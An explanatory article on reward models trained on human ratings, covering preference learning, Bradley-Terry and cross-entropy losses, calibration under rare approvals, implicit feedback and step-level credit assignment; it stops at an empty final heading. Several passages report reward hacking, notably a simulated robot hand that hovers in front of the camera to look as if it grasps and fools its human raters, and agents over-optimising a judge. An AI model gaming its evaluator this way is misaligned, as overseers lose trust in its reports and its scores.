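# Learned judges trained on human ratings, and when people should take assessment back

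## Why let a model judge an AI in place of people?

A learned judge is a model trained on human ratings to predict how people would rate an AI system's behaviour. Developers build one because people cannot rate everything the system does during training. They collect a limited number of ratings, train the judge on them, and use it to score the rest of the system's behaviour. Most papers call this judge a reward model, but some call it a discriminator, a critic or a reward predictor.

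The agent is the system being trained. It may be a chatbot that writes one reply at a time, or a program that takes hundreds of steps to click through a website or move a robot's joints. A human rating is one person's verdict on one piece of the agent's behaviour, in the simplest case a thumbs up or thumbs down. The score is the number the judge gives a piece of behaviour.

Scores matter because reinforcement learning uses them to train an agent. The agent tries things, and an algorithm changes it to do more of whatever scored well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains this with a thermostat whose target is 70°F. The thermostat earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it chooses at random, at each moment, whether to turn the heater on or off. Over many rounds, the algorithm strengthens the choices that led to points, until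 the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

A thermostat needs no judge, since one line of code can score it. Nor does a maths problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests, and Lambert describes training on such checkable tasks as the faster-moving part of the field. But code can't score a condolence letter for tact. Since people can judge tact, the score for that sort of behaviour has to come from them somehow, and the obvious way is to ask a person every time.

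### The arithmetic of asking every time

If a chatbot wrote five million replies during training and a careful rater could score 40 an hour, rating them all would take 125,000 hours, or about 62 years of full-time work. A hundred raters would need more than seven months. The delay is as bad as the cost of paying raters, because the algorithm needs scores for one batch of replies before it can change the chatbot and produce the next batch. With batches of 1,000 replies, the hundred raters would hold up training for 15 minutes after each of the 5,000 batches.

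Suppose the developer pays for 20,000 ratings instead. That takes 500 hours of work, less than a day for the same hundred people, and a judge trained on those ratings can score a batch in the time it takes a computer to process it. But people have then looked at only 0.4% of the replies, and the scores for the rest are the judge's predictions of what people would have said.

### From a trainer at the keyboard to a reward predictor

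Knox and Stone (2009) built an early version of this arrangement, called TAMER, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A person watched the agent play a game and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. From the key presses, the agent learned a model that predicted the trainer's response to each possible action in a given situation, and it took the action with the highest predicted approval. It looked only one move ahead because Knox and Stone reasoned that a person who approves of a move has already considered where it leads. The model didn't change when the trainer pressed nothing, since the trainer might just have stopped paying attention.

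Nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average, while the other methods in Knox and Stone's comparison, which learned without a trainer, cleared five or fewer. The best of those methods went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, so the agents trained on human approval learned faster at first but peaked much lower. According to a footnote, most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, and the agents kept playing, guided by a model of their trainer's approval.

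TAMER's trainers taught agents live, whereas raters today mostly judge recorded behaviour. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues tested whether that matters. They told 27 students that an agent was learning from their feedback and told another 30 that they were critiquing a recording. What the students believed had little effect on how often they gave feedback or how well the agents learned to play. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but the result is mildly reassuring.

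The step to larger systems came with Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train neural networks that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, for which direct human scoring was "prohibitively expensive". Their system ran three processes side by side:

- The agent acted in a simulated world, and reinforcement learning changed it to earn a higher predicted reward.
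- Software cut the agent's behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and showed them to a person in pairs. The person picked the better clip, called a tie, or answered that they could not tell.
- A neural network, the reward predictor, learned from all the answers so far to give higher totals to the clips that people preferred.

DeepMind (2017), the AI company that ran the project with OpenAI, said the project departed from earlier practice because the agent learned from the reward predictor rather than from rewards it collected as it explored. Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

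Christiano and colleagues needed few human comparisons to train their agents. On simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that had access to the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari video games, with 5,500 comparisons per game. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, it beat an agent trained by the same algorithm on the game's own score, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, while the game gave points only for overtaking. Each answer took three to five seconds, and whole experiments used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. For each Atari game, raters compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, or 275,000 steps in total, about half a percent of the 50 million in a run. The computing for such a run cost an estimated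 $25 and the labour for 5,000 answers about $36, so human time was no longer the overwhelming expense.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes teaching a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score. The training used about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent gathered about 70 hours of experience. For comparison, OpenAI researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, and it produced a less elegant flip.

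Because people can answer so few questions, the choice of questions matters. Christiano and colleagues trained three predictors, each on a different random sample of the comparisons. They generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they meant to show, had all three predictors predict the answer to each, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions differed most. If three predictors trained on nearly the same evidence disagree, that evidence probably does not settle the answer. The idea is sensible, but on some tasks the method did worse than picking pairs at random, and the team called it a crude approximation.

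The timing of the comparisons also mattered. In the robot tasks, a quarter of them came from the random movements of an untrained agent, and the rest arrived during training at a slowly falling rate. Christiano and colleagues also tested gathering all the comparisons at the beginning. On Pong, the table-tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, and rallies went on without end. Rater error was not the cause, because the labels in this test came from the game's own score. As an agent improves, it reaches situations that are missing from the early clips. A predictor trained on those clips "captures only part of the true reward", and the agent maximised that part. The team concluded that human feedback has to continue during training.

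According to Lambert, researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019. OpenAI credited the method in its ChatGPT announcement. The main change was in what people judge, since a chatbot's whole reply usually counts as a single action and gets a single score.

### Two meanings of "discriminator"

The word "discriminator" causes confusion because an older and still current use of it means something else. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained agents to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. Their discriminator, D, looks at a situation *s* and an action *a* and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is high if the action looks like the agent's and low if it looks like the expert's. Training adjusts D to increase

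E_agent[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))]

where each E is an average over that party's behaviour. Reinforcement learning then changes the agent to push the same quantity down, which it does by acting in ways that D takes for the expert's. The two steps alternate. If the agent ever matches the expert exactly, D can do no better than answer one half every time. On nine simulated control tasks the method almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance.

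*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the labels used to train an imitation discriminator record whether behaviour came from the expert or the learner. A learned judge is trained on whether people approved of the behaviour. An agent that finds a better move than the expert's loses reward from the discriminator, because the move identifies it as the learner, while a judge trained on approval can reward a backflip that no person could demonstrate.

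Imitation discriminators also have a practical advantage, because new examples of the agent's behaviour can be labelled automatically as the agent's. Stanford's *Learning Rewards*, a set of course slides, recommends a similar method for classifiers that recognise when a robot has reached its goal. It suggests continually adding the states the robot visits to the negative examples, so that the robot cannot exploit the classifier's errors. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a person has to look at new behaviour before it has a label, so the supply of ratings is a constant problem with learned judges but hardly arises with imitation discriminators.

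*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) defines "binary discrimination", in the sense relevant to learned judges, as training a model to tell samples of correct behaviour from samples of incorrect behaviour. In its experiments, models trained on ranked examples did much better than models trained only to imitate good behaviour, but binary discrimination typically gave little benefit over imitation.

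### Trained judges and prompted judges

A developer who wants scores today has an easier option than collecting ratings. General language models can grade things on request: one writes out the criteria, pastes in the behaviour and asks for a verdict. A prompted judge of this kind has not learned from any human ratings of the task at hand. It applies whatever notion of quality its general training left it with. (Some developers also train language models specifically to write verdicts, which blurs the line.)

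For web applications, training a judge on human ratings adds little accuracy. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on 20,160 human choices between pairs of applications and tested it on 6,858 newer pairs. They gave both this judge and the prompted judges the code and a record of another AI system trying out the application. The trained judge agreed with people 70.2% of the time and the best prompted judge 69.1%. With a gap that small, a developer could easily choose whichever judge is more convenient. Chi and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off, because a prompted judge requires no data or computing for training, while a trained one can be more accurate and costs less to run.

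The results are very different for scientific judgement. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists on hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. They gave three prompted models the same rubric and scale. No model's ratings correlated with the experts' above 0.35 on any quality, from novelty to the chance of being true. The experts rated weak ideas harshly, while the models placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely helped. A fairly small model trained on the experts' preferences beat the leading judge models by up to 27%, and agreed with the experts more than reviewers agree with one another.

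The prompted models in that study date from 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. Bao and colleagues also tested three top-ranked reward models trained on other people's preferences about other things, and these scored near chance on novelty. So training on human ratings helped only when the ratings concerned the same kind of case. A plausible reading of the two studies is that a prompted judge does fine where ordinary taste is enough, since a general model has absorbed plenty of that, but falls behind where the verdict depends on specialist knowledge.

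### Three uses and two ways to fail

A judge's most important use is as a training signal, where its score becomes the agent's reward. Chi and colleagues used a judge this way to train a model that builds websites, and the trained model's win rate against its starting version was 6.7 percentage points higher. A judge can also serve as a filter. The agent writes several replies and the user sees only the highest-scoring one, or the developer drops low-scoring examples from a training set. Developers can also use a judge to check a new version of an agent before release, by comparing its scores with the old version's on a fixed set of tasks.

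The judge's mistakes do more harm in some of these uses than in others. When the judge is used as a filter, a mistake spoils one choice. In training, a mistake that favours some odd behaviour makes the agent produce more of it. With enough training, real quality can fall while the score still climbs, which is called over-optimisation. A release check is worth little if it relies on the same judge that supplied the reward, because the agent has already adapted to that judge's errors.

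One of the two main sources of a judge's errors is a lack of data for the case at hand, as in the endless Pong rallies. Reinforcement learning makes this more likely because the agent moves toward states with high scores, and according to Stanford's slides, those may be states the classifier never saw in training. Collecting ratings of the new situations would fix this.

The judge may also have learned the wrong thing from data that looked adequate. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, where it only seemed to be grasping, and the human evaluators approved. More ratings from the same camera would have reinforced the judge's error. Adding thick white lines to the scene helped because they let the evaluators judge depth. Picking clips on which predictors disagreed would probably not have caught the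 problem, since three predictors trained on those approvals would have tended to agree.

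## How is a judge trained from thumbs up and thumbs down?

A judge is trained on records of past behaviour. Each record holds the context (for a chatbot, the conversation so far), the response, and the rating, which developers write as 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down. The judge learns to predict the rating from the context and the response alone.

Developers seldom build such a model from nothing. They take a language model, which can already process text, and change its last layer. A language model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and its output layer converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next word. In the most common design, according to Lambert, a much smaller layer produces a single number, z, from the hidden state at the end of the response:

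z = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights of the same length. The dot means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the results. b is one more adjustable number.

Since z can be any number, positive or negative, the logistic function σ turns it into a probability p that a person would give a thumbs up:

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives 0.5, a z of 2 gives 0.88, and a z of −2 gives 0.12. Going the other way, z is the logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p).

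### The loss, and one update by hand

Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction was. For yes-or-no ratings the usual one is binary cross-entropy, where r is the rating:

L = −[r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p)]

The loss is −log p after a thumbs up and −log(1 − p) after a thumbs down, where p is the judge's predicted probability of a thumbs up. If the judge gave a reply 0.9, the loss is 0.11 after a thumbs up and 2.30 after a thumbs down. A more confident mistake produces a larger loss, so at 0.99 a thumbs down gives 4.61.

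To reduce the loss, the training algorithm needs its slope, which shows how L changes as z changes. After a thumbs up, L equals log(1 + e^(−z)), and its slope is p − 1. After a thumbs down, L equals log(1 + e^z), and its slope is p. One formula covers both cases:

dL/dz = p − r

The slope is just the prediction minus the rating. For each weight, the algorithm multiplies this by the matching number in the hidden state.

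Take a toy judge whose hidden state has two numbers, h = (2, −1), with weights w = (0.5, 0.3) and b = −0.2.

1. The output is z = 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) − 0.2 = 0.5, so p = 0.622.
2. The person gave a thumbs down, so r = 0. The loss is −log(0.378) = 0.974 and the slope is 0.622.
3. The slopes for the two weights are 0.622 × 2 = 1.245 and 0.622 × (−1) = −0.622. The slope for b is 0.622.
4. With a step size of 0.1, each parameter moves by a tenth of its slope in the opposite direction. The weights become 0.376 and 0.362, and b becomes −0.262.
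5. The same reply now gets z = 0.13 and p = 0.532, and the loss has dropped to 0.758.

A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, and training usually updates the language model too, which changes how it computes h. Lambert notes that developers mostly train on the data only once, because a judge trained repeatedly on the same ratings tends to overfit.

When people disagree about a reply, a score trained with cross-entropy settles, with enough data, at the share of people who approve. If 70 out of 100 people approve, the average slope is p − 0.7, which is zero only when the score p is 0.7.

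### Ranking well and being badly calibrated

Developers test a judge on held-out ratings, which are ratings they didn't use in training. Held-out accuracy is the share of these ratings that the judge predicts correctly, counting a score above 0.5 as a predicted thumbs up. This measure is easy to understand but can be very misleading. If only one rating in a thousand is a thumbs up, a judge that always predicts thumbs down is 99.9% accurate, but it's useless because it makes the same prediction for every reply.

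AUC avoids this problem. It is the chance that the judge scores a random good case above a random bad one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 no matter how rare good cases are. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values. If a judge is calibrated, people approve about 70% of the cases it scores 0.7.

A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Ten people each rated a reply, and three approved.

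| Person's rating | Judge's score | Score after dividing the odds by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| up | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| up | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| down | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| up | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| down | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| down | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| down | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| down | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| down | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| down | 0.70 | 0.10 |

There are 3 × 7 = 21 ways to pair an approved reply with a disapproved one, and the judge orders 20 of them correctly, so its AUC is 0.95. Yet its scores average 0.85 when people approved only 30% of the replies, and its accuracy is 30%, because it predicts a thumbs up every time. Dividing all the odds by 20 brings the average down to 0.29 and raises accuracy to 80%. The order has not changed, so neither has the AUC. (Ten cases are far too few to check calibration in practice, since one needs many cases at each level of score.)

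### When thumbs up are rare

Inflated scores like these often come from the way developers handle rare approvals. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. They raised the share of hearts to 10% in their judge's training data. Developers have reason to add hearts, since a million randomly chosen messages would contain only about 1,000, but the judge then learns its base rate from the altered mix.

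Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. It splits the odds that a reply gets a heart into two factors:

odds for this reply = (how much commoner such replies are among hearted messages than among the rest) × (overall odds of a heart)

Adding hearts to the mix doesn't change the comparison in the first bracket, as long as the developer picks messages at random within each group. It changes the overall odds from 0.001/0.999, or 1 to 999, to 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. The judge's odds are therefore 999/9 = 111 times too high, and dividing them by 111 corrects them.

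An output of 0.5 means odds of 1. The corrected odds are 1/111, which is a probability of 1/112, or about 0.9%.

| Judge's output | True chance of a heart |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.9% |
| 0.90 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

The correction subtracts log 111, about 4.7, from every score when expressed in terms of z. This doesn't change the order of the replies, so a developer who only wants the best of four can skip it. It matters to anyone who sets a cut-off or reads the score as a probability.

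The correction does not always work. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) gives an equivalent formula, based on the share of majority cases the developer keeps, and warns that it can produce poor probabilities for some kinds of model, such as random forests. The correction can also fail when the extra rare cases are artificial. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested it on models trained with SMOTE, which creates new rare-class examples by blending real ones. The typical gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after. Refitting the scores to held-out data reduced the gap to 0.026. A developer who supplements scarce approvals with AI-written imitations would probably have the same problem.

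Rebalancing may not improve ranking. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, cites experiments with logistic regression in which rebalancing made models strongly overestimate the rare class without raising AUC. Moving the cut-off improved the balance between the two kinds of error just as much. Those models were much simpler than today's judges, so the result may not carry over, but it suggests that the main benefit of rebalancing is to save computation.

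### No click is not a thumbs down

So far every reply has had a rating. Most replies in everyday use get none, and it's tempting to count them all as thumbs down. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, explain the mistake with a simple equation:

click = satisfied × acts

Each term is 0 or 1. A click, copy or share happens only if the user likes the reply and also bothers to act.

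Suppose 60% of replies satisfy their users, and 5% of satisfied users click thumbs up. Then 3 of every 100 replies get a thumbs up. Of the other 97, 57 also satisfied their users, so a developer who labels all 97 as thumbs down gets 59% of those labels wrong.

The 5% varies with the kind of reply, because people often copy a good factual answer into a document and rarely copy a friendly chat. Suppose satisfied users click on half of the factual answers and 2% of the chats. If both kinds of reply satisfy 60% of users, factual answers get clicks 30% of the time and chats 1.2%, so a judge trained on clicks would learn to prefer facts to conversation. If the rate were 5% for every kind of reply, the judge's ranking would be right, and dividing the predicted chance of a click by 0.05 would give the chance that the user was satisfied.

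Learning from positive and unlabelled examples means treating clicked replies as good and the rest as unknown. Wang, Yang and colleagues train two predictors side by side, one for the chance p that the user is satisfied and one for the chance t that the user acts. If a reply got no click, the chance that the user was satisfied anyway is

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

With p = 0.6 and t = 0.05, this is 0.59. With t = 0.5, it is 0.43, because a missing click is stronger evidence of a bad reply when people click more often. In the first case, the method counts the unclicked reply as 59% thumbs up and 41% thumbs down in the cross-entropy loss, then updates both predictors and repeats.

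The team tested this on three datasets with explicit ratings by simulating which users would act and hiding the others' approvals. They measured R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that the judge's predictions account for. Compared with treating silence as disapproval, their method raised R² from 0.55 to 0.79, from 0.15 to 0.52 and from 0.12 to 0.31. Among existing methods that assume the same t for every reply, the best on each dataset reached 0.75, 0.48 and 0.28, so most of the gain came from no longer counting silence as disapproval.

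Real users may be harder to model than simulated ones. Clicks reveal only the product p × t. If 3% of some kind of reply gets clicks, the replies may be good and the users reluctant to click, or the replies may be bad and the users eager to click, and the data fit both explanations equally well. The team's proof that the method is unbiased assumes correct estimates of how the unclicked replies divide between good and bad, which are hard to get. Asking people to rate a random sample of unclicked replies would help with those estimates.

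A judge can also be trained on what users write after a reply. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages to chatbots. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous reply, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. To train a judge, the researchers dropped replies whose follow-ups remained unclear and counted a relevant follow-up question as mild approval. This left 186,000 examples, graded on a four-level scale from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction.

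Cross-entropy extends easily to grades. The judge answers three yes-or-no questions (is the reply above grade 1, above grade 2, above grade 3?), and training adds up the three losses. The score is 1 plus the three probabilities, so answers of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give 2.8. On a test where the worse reply has the more attractive style, the larger of the team's two judges reached 69.7%, against at most 62.8% for the conventional judges in the comparison. It trailed most of them on an older general test. For the same amount of data, judges trained on messages from ten times as many users were consistently better.

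### One reply or two

The alternative to rating single replies is to show people two replies to the same request and ask which is better. The standard way to learn from such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each reply a score s and sets the chance that a person prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = σ(s_A − s_B)

The loss is cross-entropy again, applied to the difference:

L = −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected)

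If the chosen reply scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.7, the model gives the person's choice a probability of σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. Training then pushes the two scores further apart.

Comparisons remove the effect of differences in raters' standards. Suppose each rater has a leniency c, and a reply with score s gets a thumbs up with probability σ(s + c). If s = 0, a generous rater with c = 1 approves the reply 73% of the time, and a strict one with c = −1 only 27%. A judge trained on their single ratings has to treat this difference as noise or, worse, learns which rater gave which rating. When a rater compares two replies, the same c is added to both scores and cancels out. This may partly explain why Christiano and colleagues found comparisons more consistent than absolute scores.

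Absolute quality cancels out too. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the predicted choices, so a judge trained on comparisons doesn't measure whether either reply was good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may be the less wrong of two wrong ones. A score of −14.5 from such a judge is meaningful only relative to the scores of other replies to the same request. These scores can be used to pick the best of several replies, but not to decide whether a reply is good enough to send.

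Single ratings keep some information about absolute quality, and they are much easier to collect than comparisons because ordinary users normally see one reply at a time. But they make it harder to tell what the person was reacting to. A thumbs down at the end of a long conversation may be about the last reply, an earlier one or the topic. When someone compares two replies to the same request, the topic and the earlier conversation are the same for both.

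Han and colleagues measured how much accuracy a judge loses when it learns from separately labelled replies instead of pairs. They took a public dataset of choices between two replies, kept one reply at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if people had chosen it and 0 if they had rejected it. A judge trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at predicting choices than one trained on the full pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. That is a small loss, especially since the judge saw half as many replies. But the labels came from careful comparisons, whereas real users sometimes click casually or give no rating, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a judge would learn from users' thumbs.

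Some developers have tried to get more information from each comparison. Raters can say how much better the chosen reply is, and for Llama 2 Meta added a term to the loss that required a bigger gap in scores when the preference was strong. Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team dropped the term after its benefits shrank. Raters can also rank several replies at once, as they did for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They ranked four to nine replies per request, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Because those pairs overlap heavily, scattering them through the data made the judge overfit, so OpenAI averaged each request's pairs into one update.

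### Asking what was good about it

A thumbs up or down doesn't show why the rater gave it, and neither does a choice between two replies. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained judges on yes-or-no verdicts about named principles, such as clarity or accuracy. They prefer yes or no to a five-point scale because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and the difference between concise and very concise is even harder to define.

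The verdicts came from written reviews, in which up to three people had each described a reply in a paragraph. A language model extracted the principles from each review, each with a yes or no verdict and a supporting quotation. The team discarded principles that a reply only partly met and kept only those that all its reviewers had raised in similar terms, which left about 100,000 of 1.2 million. In a check of 126 samples, the majority of three human annotators agreed with the extracted verdict 88.9% of the time.

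Their judge takes the context, the reply and one principle as input and predicts "Yes" or "No". Its score is log P(Yes) − log P(No). If the two probabilities add up to 1, this score is the log-odds z from before, computed from the language model's own output layer. The team compared several judges on two benchmarks that test how often a judge picks the better of two replies.

| What the judge learned from | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
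|---|---|---|
| Choices between two replies (Bradley-Terry) | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Yes or no on helpfulness alone | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Many principles, tested with "accuracy of information" throughout | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Many principles, tested with one suited to each category | 83.6% | 76.3% |

The main result, in the last row, depends partly on a hint. For each category of test question, the team gave the judge the principle that best described that category, but they gave the Bradley-Terry judge no such hint. Without it, the lead over Bradley-Terry shrinks from 5.1 points to 3.4 on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench. So training on principles seems to help somewhat, and knowing which principle matters for a given question helps further.

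*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of AI-generated images, looked at a case where nobody knows which aspects matter. It used about 5,000 images that people had rated for overall satisfaction. One judge learned to predict the overall rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 finer attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or showed the requested objects, and then combined them. The overall-rating judge had the higher AUC. When people compared the images each kind of judge had picked, 25.6% of votes went to the overall-rating judge's picks and 24.9% to the attribute judge's, and people were unsure in about half of the cases.

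Collins and colleagues then replaced the human ratings with an artificial rule that depended on exactly three attributes. A judge trained on those three beat the overall judge, while one trained on the wrong attributes did far worse. AI models supplied the attribute labels in both experiments, so poor labels may also explain the disappointing result with real ratings. Still, that result fits with the later work on principles, which took its aspects from the reviewers' own words rather than from a list drawn up in advance.

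### A judge that labels data for the agent

A judge's verdicts can also serve as training data. Developers can instead skip the judge and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the agent itself to make the replies people chose more probable and the rejected ones less probable. DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning, but the agent learns only from the pairs that people labelled.

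Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, brought the judge back to stretch those labels further. Their method repeats a short cycle:

1. The agent writes pairs of new replies.
2. The judge, which they call a discriminator, picks the better reply in each pair, and DPO trains the agent on these picks.
3. At intervals, a trusted source labels a small selection of the new pairs, and these labels update both the judge and the agent.

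Over a run, the trusted source supplied between 1,000 and 4,000 new labels on most tasks, and the judge supplied 16,000 to 64,000. On one task, which rewarded replies for including words from a list, the agent did as well with the judge and 100 new trusted labels as it did with 300 and no judge. The judge's advantage was unclear on arithmetic expressions. The trusted labels came from formulas and other AI models, not people, so they lacked the noise of human ratings.

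Updating the judge made a large difference. A judge trained on 50,000 comparisons at the start and never updated became less accurate on most tasks as the agent's replies changed, and at some points it was right only about half the time, no better than chance. The regularly updated judge stayed well above chance with far fewer labels. Keeping the judge separate from the agent also helped. When the agent acted as its own judge, training failed to converge on two of the four tasks, probably because the agent learned from its own labelling mistakes.

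Peng and colleagues have since taken this approach with a judge trained on ordinary users' reactions. They used the judge to guide DPO on new replies, and the resulting model improved at mathematical reasoning, following instructions and creative writing.

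## How can one rating of a long task become scores for an agent's steps?

People usually read all of a chatbot's reply before rating it, but when they rate an agent that repaired a program or filled in web forms, they often see only the result of hundreds of actions. A single thumbs down then applies to all of those actions, even though most may have been fine. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for working out which actions led to the rating.

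*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment in language models. In one set-up it describes, coding agents averaged about 64 turns per task. The simplest training methods give every turn the same credit, so if an agent makes a wrong call at turn 3, makes dozens of correct ones afterwards and fails the task, training discourages all of them equally.

The errors in this crude credit average out over enough runs, because good actions turn up more often in runs that succeed. But that can take a lot of runs. If a mistake lowers the chance of success from 60% to 50%, it takes about 200 runs with the mistake and 200 without it for the difference in success rates to reach twice its standard error.

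A more exact method is to return to the moment before an action, try a different action, let the agent finish the task many times each way, and compare the average results. Ten reruns from each of 64 turns would mean 640 partial runs to score one task. Going back is often impossible because the agent has already done something that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

Ordinary logs can't replace the reruns. Zhang proves that a record of actions and outcomes may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent restarts a server in half of its runs, for reasons that leave no trace in the log, and every run succeeds. Perhaps every run would succeed with a restart, and the runs that had one would have failed without it. Or perhaps every run would succeed without a restart, and the runs that didn't have one would have failed with it. The logs would be the same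 in both cases, but always restarting would succeed 50 percentage points more often than never restarting in the first case and 50 points less often in the second.

Developers therefore mostly settle for a judge's estimate of how good each step was. Zhang treats these estimates as predictions and would call them causal credit only after someone has checked them against reruns.

### Marking progress and mistakes

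One way to train a judge of steps is to have people point out the steps that mattered. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind did this on a large scale in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In a simulated house, a person gave an agent instructions or asked it questions for five minutes at a time. The agent had already learned the basics by imitating recordings of people in the same role.

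Raters then went through the recordings and clicked on moments when the agent made progress or went wrong. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, then under the guidelines, picking up the duck and entering the bedroom were progress, and knocking over other objects was a mistake. Raters made about 14 marks per episode. The full dataset had 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, or roughly 30,000 hours of recordings.

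The team compared moments within one episode rather than whole episodes, because episodes with different rooms and instructions are hard to compare. A good mark between two moments means the rater prefers the later one, and a bad mark means the rater prefers the earlier one.

Their judge outputs a number U, for utility, based on everything the agent has seen and heard up to a given moment. Training takes an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂, and applies the Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section to the two values of U:

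- If there are only good marks between the moments, L = −log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)), which pushes U up over that stretch.
- If there are only bad marks, L = −log σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂)), which pushes U down.
- If there are no marks, L = C × (U(t₂) − U(t₁))², which keeps U roughly level. C is a constant that sets how much this matters.
- If there are both good and bad marks, training skips the pair.

The team called this inter-temporal Bradley-Terry modelling. The agent's reward at each step is the change in U:

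reward at step t = U(t + 1) − U(t)

In one test episode, a person asked the agent to make a row of yellow fruits. The reward rose when the agent picked up a yellow fruit and when it put the fruit on the floor. The reward fell when the agent grabbed a red fruit. Human raters had marked the same moments. The values of U in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Moment | Rater's mark | U | Reward |
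|---|---|---|---|
| Person gives the instruction | none | 0.0 | |
| Agent picks up a yellow fruit | good | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Agent puts it on the floor | good | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Agent grabs a red fruit | bad | 1.3 | −0.9 |

From the instruction to the moment the fruit is on the floor, all the marks are good and U rises by 2.2, so the loss for that pair is 0.11. From that moment to the red fruit, there is one bad mark and U falls by 0.9, so the loss is 0.34. From the instruction to the red fruit, there are both good and bad marks, so training does not use that pair.

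The three rewards add up to 1.3, which is the last U minus the first. An agent therefore can't build up reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same fruit, as long as each drop lowers U by as much as each pick-up raises it.

The team also generated examples of bad behaviour automatically. For about a third of the episodes, software replaced an instruction or a spoken reply with one from a different episode, so that what the agent did or said no longer fitted.

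They also tried a more direct design, in which the judge predicted at each step whether a rater would mark that step as good, mark it as bad or leave it unmarked. Agents trained on those predictions beat the agent that had only imitated people, but did significantly worse than agents trained on changes in U. This is probably because exactly when a rater clicks is somewhat arbitrary, which matters less if the judge only has to order two moments correctly.

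During reinforcement learning, the software recreated the start of recorded episodes and replayed the person's instructions while the agent acted freely. Because the instructions were recorded, the agent couldn't get answers to clarifying questions, so it couldn't learn much about conversation this way. On a scripted test of putting one object next to another, more imitation training had stopped helping, but reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. In live sessions, people judged 89% of the trained agent's interactions successful, significantly more than for the imitation-only agent. That was 92% or 93% of the rate people achieved in the same role (the paper gives both figures). The gains were larger for moving things around than for answering questions.

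The team also trained agents on hand-written rewards for six scripted tasks. Those agents did well on the six tasks but poorly with people, who phrase their requests in many ways. This is fairly good evidence that the human marks contained something the hand-written rewards lacked.

The marking took more than one round. For the request to build a tower, the team collected 55,000 episodes with the original agent, trained a judge and a new agent, and then collected 66,000 more episodes with the new agent. Each round produced a better agent, and the second agent outscored people on this task. The paper describes this kind of judge as local, because its verdicts are useful only for behaviour close to the current agent's.

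### Judging an agent by whether its code survives

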